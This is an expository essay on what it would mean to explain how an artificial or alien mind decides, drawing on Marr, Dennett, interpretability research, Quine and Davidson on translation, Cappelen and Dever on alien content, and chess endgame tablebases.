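# What it would mean to explain how an alien or artificial mind decides

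## What explaining a decision procedure could mean

A decision procedure is whatever steps take a system from its situation to its choice, whether or not anyone wrote them down. A chess player has one, and so do a thermostat and a program that ranks job applicants. Psychologists and philosophers of mind have tried to explain how people decide, but explaining a system that decides in a way no human does is a different task. Philosophers have imagined such systems as aliens, and engineers now build them as neural networks that play games, write text and prove theorems. Engineers can measure how well a network performs but often cannot explain a particular output. Researchers disagree about what would count as an explanation of such a system and how to tell whether a person has understood one.

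### One sum, three procedures

Suppose three clerks add 47 and 38. The first looks up the answer in a printed table of ten thousand entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The second starts at 47 and counts up 38 more on her fingers. The third writes one number under the other, adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 4 and 3. All three get 85, and they will agree on every other pair in the table unless one of them makes a mistake.

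An input-output explanation describes what a system does in each situation but not how. One such explanation covers all three clerks. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that cause the output, so each clerk needs a different one. The difference matters when something goes wrong or the task changes. A misprint in the table spoils only one sum. The clerk who loses count is out by one or two. The clerk who forgets to carry answers 75, and will be out by ten on every similar sum. For three-digit numbers she needs only one more column, whereas the table grows to a million entries. Nobody could foresee any of this from a list of correct answers. Chess endgame tables raise, on a far larger scale, the question of whether reading from a table is deciding at all.

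### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to argue that one has to understand such a device at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A register adds, and Marr explains why with four rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, nor should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, but a register that went back to zero on reaching 100, as a clock hand does at twelve, would also obey all four. A further rule, that another purchase never lowers the bill, would exclude it.

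At the algorithmic level, one chooses a representation for the numbers and a series of steps for transforming them. The two choices depend on each other. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the carrying method works only in the first two, where a digit's place fixes its value. The notation also affects which facts are easy to see, such as powers of ten in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary. The third level is the hardware. A child carrying digits on paper and a register made of transistors can carry out the same algorithm in very different hardware. The three clerks, by contrast, use three algorithms for the same computation on much the same hardware.

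Marr wanted all three levels because knowing the parts of a system rarely amounts to knowing the whole. Physicists, for example, do not explain the pressure of a gas by writing an equation for every molecule. He thought the levels were only loosely connected, so a given fact may need explaining at one level but not another. The division into three is a convenience. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four levels, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, divides the hardware level into three.

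An outsider can investigate which algorithm a system follows by studying its breakdowns, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr relied on this method, and such evidence persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth vision. But inferring an algorithm from behaviour is risky. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now show much of the behaviour psychologists had taken as evidence for symbolic rules in human thought, which weakens the case that people follow such rules.

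People know the computational level best in the case of a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers write the training objective, while the algorithm emerges from training. The objective alone supports some surprising predictions. For example, a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. In experiments by McCoy and colleagues that Ku and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. The prediction was correct, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counted.

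### Dennett's three stances

Marr classified explanations, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett classified predictions by what the predictor assumes. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer as its example, but a pocket calculator adding 47 and 38 also works. From the physical stance, one works out what the display will show from the state of the battery and circuits and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but extremely laborious. From the design stance, one assumes that the calculator works as its makers intended and expects 85 without opening the case. From the intentional stance, one treats the calculator as a rational agent that has received two numbers and wants their correct total, and again expects 85.

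The design and intentional stances make prediction easier by adding assumptions. Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether springs or silicon chips drive it. They only have to assume that the clock works as designed. If somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, that assumption fails, and we can predict its behavior only from physics. With the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is a good one for the system's goals.

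In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that the intentional stance is useful when it shows what varied behaviors have in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different cues. A physiological account may show nothing that unites these behaviors, but "it is looking for food" does. The intentional stance seems to add nothing to an account of a calculator, because a calculator's behavior has no such variety.

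Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent did better to take the intentional stance and ask which move was most rational. He regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. He extended the intentional stance to creatures on a distant planet, however unlike humans, provided natural selection had fitted them to their surroundings. But he conceded that the prediction may fail if the person predicting is worse than the machine at finding the best move. This is the normal situation with a superhuman system, one that is better at its task than the best human. An opponent can be confident that such a machine will win and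 still have little idea which move it will play next.

### What it takes to understand an explanation

An explanation can exist even if nobody has read it. Understanding is a person's grasp of an explanation, shown by what they can then predict, do, repair or teach. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, illustrates this difference with an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming has named the cause correctly. But she understands why the planet warms only if she can connect the cause to the effect, which requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

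Many philosophers use the word "grasping" for what this student lacks, which is seeing how the pieces of an explanation depend on one another. The word is a metaphor, and people are poor judges of whether they have grasped something. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they systematically overestimated their own understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues cite this work in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024), and therefore replace the metaphor with six abilities that a researcher can test: recognizing what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting, intervening, explaining, and designing such a system from scratch.

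Speith and colleagues use software that ranks job applicants as their running example. A hiring manager who reads that an applicant came tenth has recognized the output, which is enough to follow the recommendation. A consultant who has seen many rankings may be able to predict the next one without knowing how the program works. A developer who wants to remove a bias has to know what to change inside the program. The later abilities tend to be harder, but Speith and colleagues do not assume that having one means having all the earlier ones. Someone may be able to explain an output but not judge whether it was appropriate, because they don't know enough about the job.

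Páez also judges understanding by what it lets a person do. Someone who understands a system can say what would have happened had things been different, and may be able to fix, improve, profit from or game it. More contentiously, Páez claims that the account they rely on need not be true. He had already argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that strictly true explanations of opaque networks are mostly unattainable, and that simplified models can give understanding without them.

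Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends a similar view with an analogy from physics. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never attracted one another. Although they do, students still learn something real about pressure and temperature from the law, because within known limits the attraction makes little difference. Fleisher argues that LIME, a method for explaining single decisions of an opaque classifier, is useful in the same way. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph, and records how the classifier labels each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those labels, and the weights show which patches mattered. In one case, LIME revealed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

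Critics answer that the weighted sum works nothing like the classifier and sometimes disagrees with it, so it offers a rationalization and a false sense of insight. Páez accepts useful falsehoods, but he also doubts local methods of this kind because they show a user which features mattered to one output but not why. He cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which maps of the influential parts of an image gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images.

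The clerks suggest a way to judge such cases. Somebody who rounds 47 and 38 to 50 and 40 will predict 90. The rule never misses by more than ten, and it correctly implies that the tens matter most. It is not faithful to the third clerk, in the sense that its steps are not her steps, and it would be useless to a supervisor who wanted to know why she once answered 75. The gas law earns its keep in the same limited way. Whether an idealization gives understanding depends on what the person needs to do with it, so it helps to have a fixed set of things to ask for:

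1. Can the person predict the system, including in situations nobody has tried?
2. Can the person carry out its procedure?
3. Can the person say why it chose this and not that?
4. Can the person change it in an intended way, or repair it?
5. Can the person teach it, so that somebody else can do these things?

A person may pass some of these tests and fail others. The clerk with the table can predict every sum and carry out the procedure, but can only point to the entry when asked why the answer is 85 and not 75. A child drilled in column addition may carry without mistakes and still not know that the small 1 stands for ten. Prediction is the weakest evidence that a person knows a mechanism, because people can learn to predict from inputs and outputs alone, as Speith and colleagues note. Researchers who study the insides of networks tend to stress the first and fourth tests. *Open Problems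 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals, such as controlling it, and does not include teaching in the definition.

### Neural networks and probes

A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. In the simplest kind, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ, the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > θ. One such unit can determine whether to carry a 1 when adding two numbers. Suppose its inputs are the two digits in the right-hand column, both weights are 1, and the threshold is 9.5. For 7 and 8 the total is 15 and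 the unit outputs 1; for 4 and 3 the total is 7 and it outputs 0. Most units in modern networks give graded outputs instead of 1 or 0. They are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and Fleisher puts the number of connections in some networks at hundreds of billions.

A neural network has too many weights to set by hand, so engineers start with random ones, run the network on examples, and have a program measure the error in each output and shift the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this until the outputs are good enough. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) distinguishes what programmers specify beforehand, such as the number of layers and the learning rule, from the structure that emerges in training. An explanation of the network's decisions has to describe the learned structure.

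After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with each input. In the example above, the carry unit's activation is 1 for one pair of digits and 0 for the other. If the next column uses that activation, it is also a representation, an internal state that stands for something and that later steps use as standing for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle of a representation (here, the activation) from its content (here, that the column has overflowed). Researchers can then ask separately what a network represents and where it does so.

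A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might want to know whether one layer of a network that has learned to add two-digit numbers contains information about overflow in the right-hand column. She runs the network on thousands of sums, records that layer's activations, and labels each record "carry" or "no carry". She then trains the probe to predict the label from the activations and tests it on sums she held back. If the probe is nearly always right, the layer contains the information.

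A probe can read the carry from a layer's activations even if the network doesn't use it. If the layer only passes along the original digits, a probe that adds the two right-hand digits and checks whether the total exceeds 9.5 will still score perfectly, because the probe computes the carry itself. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in activations, not causes. A better test is to change the suspected carry signal. If a researcher sets it to zero while the network adds 47 and 38, and the answer drops from 85 to 75, she has good evidence that later steps depend on it.

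The same problem arose in research on lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes had trouble generalizing. They also objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if it drives the system's behaviour in the appropriate way. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new data and altered the activations to check that the outputs changed in response.

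### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every weight and record every activation, which is more access than anyone can get to a brain. Páez disputes this because many different settings of the weights would fit the same data equally well, but that is a difficulty for someone who has only the data, not for someone who can read the weights in the file.

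Philosophers disagree about whether a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains its output. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that it does, however long the list is, because the output follows by deduction. Páez replies that an explanation by deduction needs general laws, and that the list describes only one particular object. The five tests help show where the list falls short. A person with the list could do the calculation in principle, although at one multiplication a second, a single pass through a hundred billion weights would take more than three thousand years. She would then have the output, but she would not know why the network had produced it rather than another, or which weights to change to get a different one, and she could teach others only the arithmetic. She also could not study the weights one at a time, because in such a network the effect of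 changing one input depends on the values of the others.

Someone explaining a network's decision would need to divide the network into parts with roles. Kästner and Crook describe a case where researchers found the relevant part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this, and highlighting the label as influential did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that responded both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

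Many single units in a network respond to several unrelated things, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and researchers have not yet agreed on a better way to divide the network into parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one division is correct, and would judge each by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and control. According to Fleisher, even if researchers learned exactly which features of the world each part tracks, those features might look arbitrary to people, because training may lead the network to group situations, when deciding, in ways that people have no words for.

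## A linguist meets an unknown language: could a mind be beyond interpretation?

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind could group things in ways that outsiders would never work out. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whom no outsider has met. She has no interpreter, and their language resembles none that she knows. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

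### What the linguist can find out

The linguist can see what is going on around the speaker and hear what he says, but listening alone will not get her far. Suppose the language has three short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them at a time, so a record of what people volunteer would never show that "Animal" is also true of every rabbit. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note when the speaker agrees.

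To do that, she must recognize agreement, and gestures can mislead her. Suppose people usually answer "Evet" or "Yok". She repeats their remarks back to them, and if they mostly reply "Evet", that word is probably "yes". Once she can tell yes from no, she can match sentences about what is happening around them with English ones. She can also translate some logical words. A word means "not" if adding it to any short sentence makes people reject what they had accepted and accept what they had rejected.

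She still cannot tell what *gavagai* refers to. It might apply to rabbits, brief stages of a rabbit's life, or attached rabbit parts. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at them all. She could point to a rabbit in the morning and again in the evening and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But she has also had to guess which local expression means "is the same as". If she guessed right, a yes means that gavagais are animals that last all day. If the expression instead means "is a stage of the same animal as", she would also get a yes if gavagais were brief stages.

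Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say or ever would say, yet translate countless sentences in incompatible ways, with no fact to make either manual right. In his view, a bilingual speaker could not decide between the manuals, because a second bilingual might pair the sentences differently and still speak both languages exactly as the first does. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes the rabbit example as the basis of Quine's "argument from below" against facts about reference.

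Anyone who interprets an unfamiliar mind from its behavior faces the same gap, but it does less harm than one might expect. No situation separates rabbits from rabbit stages, so both translations give the same predictions, and a hunter who relies on either will aim at the same spot. A more practical problem is that the linguist has tried only some situations. *Gavagai* may mean a rabbit or anything small and edible, and she cannot tell which until she learns whether speakers also use it for, say, a partridge. Users of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow faced the same problem, because its answers fitted the word "wolf" as long as the wolves stood in snow. Further questions can resolve this kind of uncertainty, but not Quine's choice between rabbits and rabbit stages.

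Quine also described a foreign way of grouping things that a linguist can discover without settling any of this. Certain islanders reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept whenever a half-brother or a pelican is present, but apparently no short one for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but none that covers both. An outsider can record this difference and learn to use the islanders' sentence correctly before she has any idea what they believe about pelicans.

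### Davidson's case against untranslatable minds

Quine's linguist has too many translations to choose from. Could she also have none, because the speakers' concepts are too foreign? Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this supposition makes no sense. His argument against a completely untranslatable language runs roughly as follows:

1. A way of conceiving the world goes with a language. Two peoples have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages.
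2. To hear noises as speech, one has to credit the speaker with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and one can hardly do that without translating the words.
3. Anyone who believes in an untranslatable language therefore needs some other sign that it is a language. Philosophers had proposed that it organizes the world, or that it fits experience.
4. One can organize only what has parts. A person who organizes a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it, and a language that sorts familiar things would be much like ours.
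5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. A foreign scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable".
6. We do not understand what truth in a language is apart from translation, so this description has no clear sense.

The last premise draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who set a test for any theory of truth. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply a sentence like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white" for every German sentence. The part after "if and only if" translates the German sentence. Davidson thought Tarski's test captured our best intuition about truth, and he saw little hope of separating truth from translation.

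This is the weakest step. Tarski's test specifies what an English account of truth in German has to deliver. Someone who cannot translate a language cannot give such an account of it, but its sentences may still be true. Davidson's second premise has more force, because it raises the question of what evidence could show that an activity is speech if nobody can interpret any of it. He applied it to a proposed way round the problem, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian is translating. If the Saturnian tells us so, we should begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

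Davidson treated partial failure separately. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Either he has mistaken the boat or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses the word differently. Any interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together in this way, and with a wholly unknown speaker she can start only by assuming that he is right about most things. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreting anyone required it, because an interpreter can identify a mistake only against a background of agreement. When a disagreement remains, no evidence forces her to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

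He concluded that no interpreter could ever have grounds for saying that another people's concepts or beliefs were utterly unlike her own. He did not conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because if we cannot make sense of schemes differing, we cannot make sense of their being the same either. He accepted that translation can fail in small ways. One language may have a word for a group of things that another language has no word or phrase for, and we can describe this difference because both languages pick out the same individual things. The islanders' pelicans fit this account, and so would a neural network that sorted familiar objects in an unfamiliar way.

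### Truths too hard to follow

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson had limited the world to what humans can understand. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the reply Nagel gave in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so could never be taught many things that other adults understand. He argues that there could be beings who understand things that we, in the same way, never could. A reviewer of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books made the point with a dog that cannot understand calculus. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, suggests that people might also mistake the part of reality they can represent for the whole of it.

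Edward objects that Nagel explains why such limits seem likely without answering Davidson's argument from Tarski that there are no untranslatable truths. He then offers a case that is consistent with that argument. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show her how on the board. She knows every word of the explanation but cannot follow it, and tests suggest that she never will. In a shorter version, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow a checkmate in two moves, but the justification for four is too long for her.

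So a person may be unable to understand a truth that their language can express. This answers the charge that Davidson let human minds set the limits of reality, but it also limits what his argument can show. Even if every statement by a superior being has an English translation, people may be unable to understand the translation. The child has difficulty because the reasoning is long, and we could fail to follow a system that outperforms every human for the same reason, even if it used only concepts we already have.

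### The lion and the bat

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On the most familiar reading, words get their meaning from a shared way of living, and a lion's life is too unlike ours for its words to mean anything to us. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, read the remark in roughly this way but are fairly optimistic that we could understand talking lions, because lions resemble us in many relevant respects. They expect more difficulty understanding the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which is alive but has no obvious goals.

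The surrounding text favors a different reading. Just before the remark about the lion, Wittgenstein describes a traveler in a country with entirely strange traditions, who has mastered the language and still does not understand the people. The traveler can translate what they say but cannot see why anyone would say it or what to do next. Perhaps we could translate the lion too and still not understand him. On this reading, the remark does not conflict with Davidson, who was concerned with translation. Dennett questioned the remark for a different reason in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He suggested that we might understand a talking lion perfectly well with the usual effort of translation, but that it would tell us almost nothing about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs. The same worry applies to any system that learns to describe itself in human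 words, since its descriptions may be easy to understand but poor evidence of how the rest of it works.

Nagel's bat raises a problem that translation would not solve. Bats find their way by emitting high-pitched cries and listening for echoes. An echo that returns after six thousandths of a second comes from something about one meter away. A biologist can find out how a bat uses such delays to intercept a moth, predict which way the bat will turn, and test her account by playing the bat a false echo. Nagel argued in 1974 that she would still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive the moth. She might imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but that would only tell her what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does.

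Nagel's argument is about experience, and it does not rule out the biologist explaining how the bat decides. She can say why it turned left instead of right, and she can make it turn right. If Nagel is correct, she can explain the turn completely and still not know what it is like to be the bat. Conversely, people know what it is like to recognize a face, but they learn very little from this about how their brains do it. Whether a machine has any experience is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can explain its choices.

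### Martians who predict people by physics

In *True Believers*, Dennett reversed the linguist's situation by making human beings the ones to be understood. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without needing the design stance or the intentional stance. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords.

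Dennett claimed that Martians who used only physics would still miss something objective. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares could have used different words or a different route, or had someone else place the order, and the market would have responded the same way. All of these events are orders for 500 shares, but a Martian who tracks only particles sees unrelated movements. Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They observe a woman answer the telephone and say that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, and the human's success with so little information would look to him like magic.

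In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained what makes such a pattern objective. One can always describe a picture made of black and white dots by listing every dot. If the picture shows stripes with a few stray dots, "stripes, except here and here" is a shorter description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data have some description more compact than the full list, whether or not anybody has found it. His other example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule that depends on their neighbors. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict, without applying the rule to any cell, that the glider will be 100 squares away after 400 steps, provided it hits nothing.

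A Martian with unlimited computing power might answer that he has missed nothing. He could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other words, and find that the market would have done the same. But to see that, he has to compare the market's behavior across many cases and ignore the rest of the physics, and by doing so he has found the pattern. Philosophers still dispute whether this makes the broker's belief a real thing inside him or only a very good summary of what he does. Dennett called his own position a mild realism and thought little more could be said for beliefs.

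An engineer with the complete file of a neural network has the same kind of data as the Martians but can't process it as fast, so she needs compact patterns far more than they do. Under Dennett's definition, a pattern can be real before anyone has noticed it, so she has some hope of finding one. But there could also be real patterns that no human could pick out, because a description can be compact even if people can't understand it.

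### Contents that people lack

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number mean that she is a poor risk. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. In the book, Cappelen and Dever try to answer it by adapting theories of human meaning to machines. In their later paper, they consider the possibility that a machine's outputs have contents that no human sentence expresses. Even the output "Lucie is high risk" might not mean what a banker would mean by it.

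Their first example is a system that searches for the cause of falling lifespans in a community. It analyzes medical records, weather, crime reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might cut across categories such as disease and violence so awkwardly that researchers would not know what kind of thing to look for. Still, they would know that the system is sorting things by whether they have the factor, and with enough examples they might learn to do the same.

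The second example removes that help. An AI system makes maps and is free to improve its own methods. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural, mixes spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols that each depend on all the others for their meaning. Its maps might end up with no names or predicates, and be unrecognizable as maps to a human reader.

Cappelen and Dever call both kinds of content alien, but the two differ. The lifespan factor may be a machine concept, one that a trained system uses and that people have no word for but could perhaps learn. A strictly alien concept would affect the system's decisions and be impossible for any human to understand. Some researchers conjecture that few machine concepts are strictly alien. The map example shows how a concept could be, but it does not establish that any system has one.

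Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that an interpreter can always find some translation, as a follower of Quine and Davidson might reply. First, the interpreter may recognize that a system is classifying things intelligently but find that none of her own categories match. Second, she may be unable to start, because the method relies on beliefs, desires or rational action, and the system may have none. The first is only a small problem for Davidson, who accepted local mismatches. The second is more serious, because his interpreter begins with sentences that a speaker holds true, and a map-making network may not hold anything true.

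Davidson could ask why anyone should count the unreadable maps as representations. With a machine, engineers can answer without translating them. Suppose a delivery robot uses the maps to reach its destinations. If engineers alter one region of a map and the robot goes wrong only in the corresponding streets, they have good evidence that the region represents those streets, even though they cannot read it. They still have to describe the robot's task in their own terms, as reaching an address. So they are still interpreting what the system achieves, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to call the system intelligent without doing that.

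### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever propose two remedies for cases where translation fails. The first, bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds to the machine's without matching it exactly. The human content may be similar to the machine's, or it may capture part of it, as a verbal description captures some of what a painting shows. It may also be a different kind of content that is reliably connected to the original. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will still understand the speaker well enough.

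Bridging works well in the lifespan case. If "poor, and more than an hour from a hospital" agrees with the system's verdict on 95 people out of 100, a health official can act on it. But if the system predicts early deaths better than any doctor, its advantage may lie in the other five, which the bridge leaves out. For the maps, bridging assumes much of what it was meant to provide, because anyone who claims to have captured part of a map's content must already be able to read that part. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a human content that plays the same role as the machine's, and they admit that our idea of that role comes from human life. Everyone knows what role pain plays, but the interpreter still has to discover the role of an unfamiliar state inside a network, and she will have to do it by experiment, as the engineers did with the robot.

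The second remedy, integration, is to adopt the machine's content by coining a word, say "gloobish", for whatever the system is picking out. Researchers have begun to coin such words for the concepts of language models. Cappelen and Dever warn that if "gloobish" just means "has the feature that makes the red light flash", its users have gained only a way to mention the machine. The word should mean the feature itself, as a patient's word for a disease can mean that disease because doctors know what it is. But deferring to an expert may require an expert who knows something, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that a machine qualifies.

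Even if that difficulty has a solution, people can share a word's meaning without understanding it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people could tell them apart. In the same way, someone might mean the right feature by "gloobish" without being able to pick out a single case. Treating anyone who has the word as having the concept assumes that integration has succeeded. Integration works where people can learn from examples to recognize new cases with the machine switched off, and can then teach others to do the same.

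## Chess endgame tables that play perfectly and give no reasons

An endgame table, or tablebase, stores the result of every possible chess position with only a few pieces left, which a computer has worked out in advance. A player who consults it can find a perfect move in any of these positions. The table is a complete input-output explanation of perfect play, whereas a linguist can test only some situations and has to guess what speakers would say in the rest.

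### Working backwards from checkmate

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on f8, and Black has only a king, on h8. This is checkmate, because the rook gives check and the white pieces cover every square the black king could reach. One move earlier, the rook was on f1 with White to move, so that position is a win in one. Before that, the black king was on g8 and its only legal move was to h8, so Black was already lost, though not in check. If the rook is on f2 instead and it is White's turn, White can move it to f1, reach that lost position and win in two.

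A program that builds a table does this for all positions at once:

1. List every position in which it is Black's turn and Black is in checkmate.
2. Add every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a position on the list.
3. Add every position with Black to move in which Black has a legal move and all of Black's moves lead to positions on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither adds anything.

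A position with White to move joins the list of White's wins if at least one move leads to a position already on the list, while a position with Black to move joins only if every move does. The round in which a position joins gives the length of the shortest forced win, and White cannot force a win from any position that never joins. The procedure must stop because the number of positions is finite. Niblett (1982) sets it out formally in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first.

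The first tables were small. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* reports that a table for king and pawn against king, published in 1977, had 98,304 entries, and one for king and queen against king and rook had about 4 million. Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, kings included, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions. *Op1*, published by the free chess site Lichess in February 2026, describes a partial table for eight pieces. The table covers positions where a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until there is a capture. Any move without a capture leads to another position of the same kind, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending that is already solved.

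This table holds about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and fills 63 tebibytes. It contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practice. One of these positions comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single move, a bishop retreat to the corner, would have saved Black, a result anyone can now look up in the table. Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece table soon, and a table for the whole game, with perhaps 10⁵⁰ positions, is infeasible.

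### What a complete table leaves out

In 1977 two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played against the queen-against-rook table at a computing congress in Toronto. The side with the queen wins from nearly every position, and masters can ordinarily win with it against any human defender. Berliner and Day took the queen and repeatedly failed to win. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defense, but the program gave no explanation and its author, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, could not supply one. The British computer scientist Donald Michie, whose account van Emden and Vellino quote, said the program had no "conceptual interface". Nothing in it corresponded to an idea such as driving the enemy king to the edge.

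If Berliner had taken the table home, he could have predicted the machine's every move, even in positions nobody had ever played, and carried out its procedure himself by looking up each position. Asked why a move was right, he could have said, for example, that it held out for 27 more moves and the alternative for only 12. But he could not have said what about the position made the difference, or taught a pupil to do anything except look positions up. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, he could not have told from the entries which ones to change, and would have had to run the whole calculation again.

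The table contains a complete proof that each winning move wins, and one might count that proof as the reason for the move. From any winning position, a reader can trace White's move, each possible reply, White's answer to each reply, and so on until mate. But if Black had just two replies at each turn, a win in thirty moves would involve about a billion lines of play. Grandmasters could no more follow a tree of this size than the child in Edward's example could follow a checkmate in four moves.

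The mechanism here is known, unlike in the example of the three clerks, where a list of correct sums left it out. The program finds the entry for the position and plays the move it leads to. That account is faithful and complete, but it would not have helped Berliner at all. Marr's other levels add only that the goal is to win and that the hardware is a computer. The masters lacked a way to group positions that are alike in some respect that matters, such as all those in which the defending king is shut in at the edge. The tables don't provide one, because each entry concerns a single position. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) calls the tables "god chess", in which "better" and "worse" lose their meaning because every result is known. Human players need those words because they have to choose a move without knowing the result.

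The size of the Lichess files suggests that the entries can be grouped and are not simply separate facts. The files take up little more than one bit per position, although for every won position they record how many moves remain until mate or a favorable capture or promotion. The data can be compressed this far only because they contain regularities, which are real patterns under Dennett's definition. But that does not make the compressed file readable. The rules of chess and the four steps above form an even shorter description. Anyone can understand it, and it determines every entry, but nobody could use it at the board, where a player needs a description that is quick to apply as well as short.

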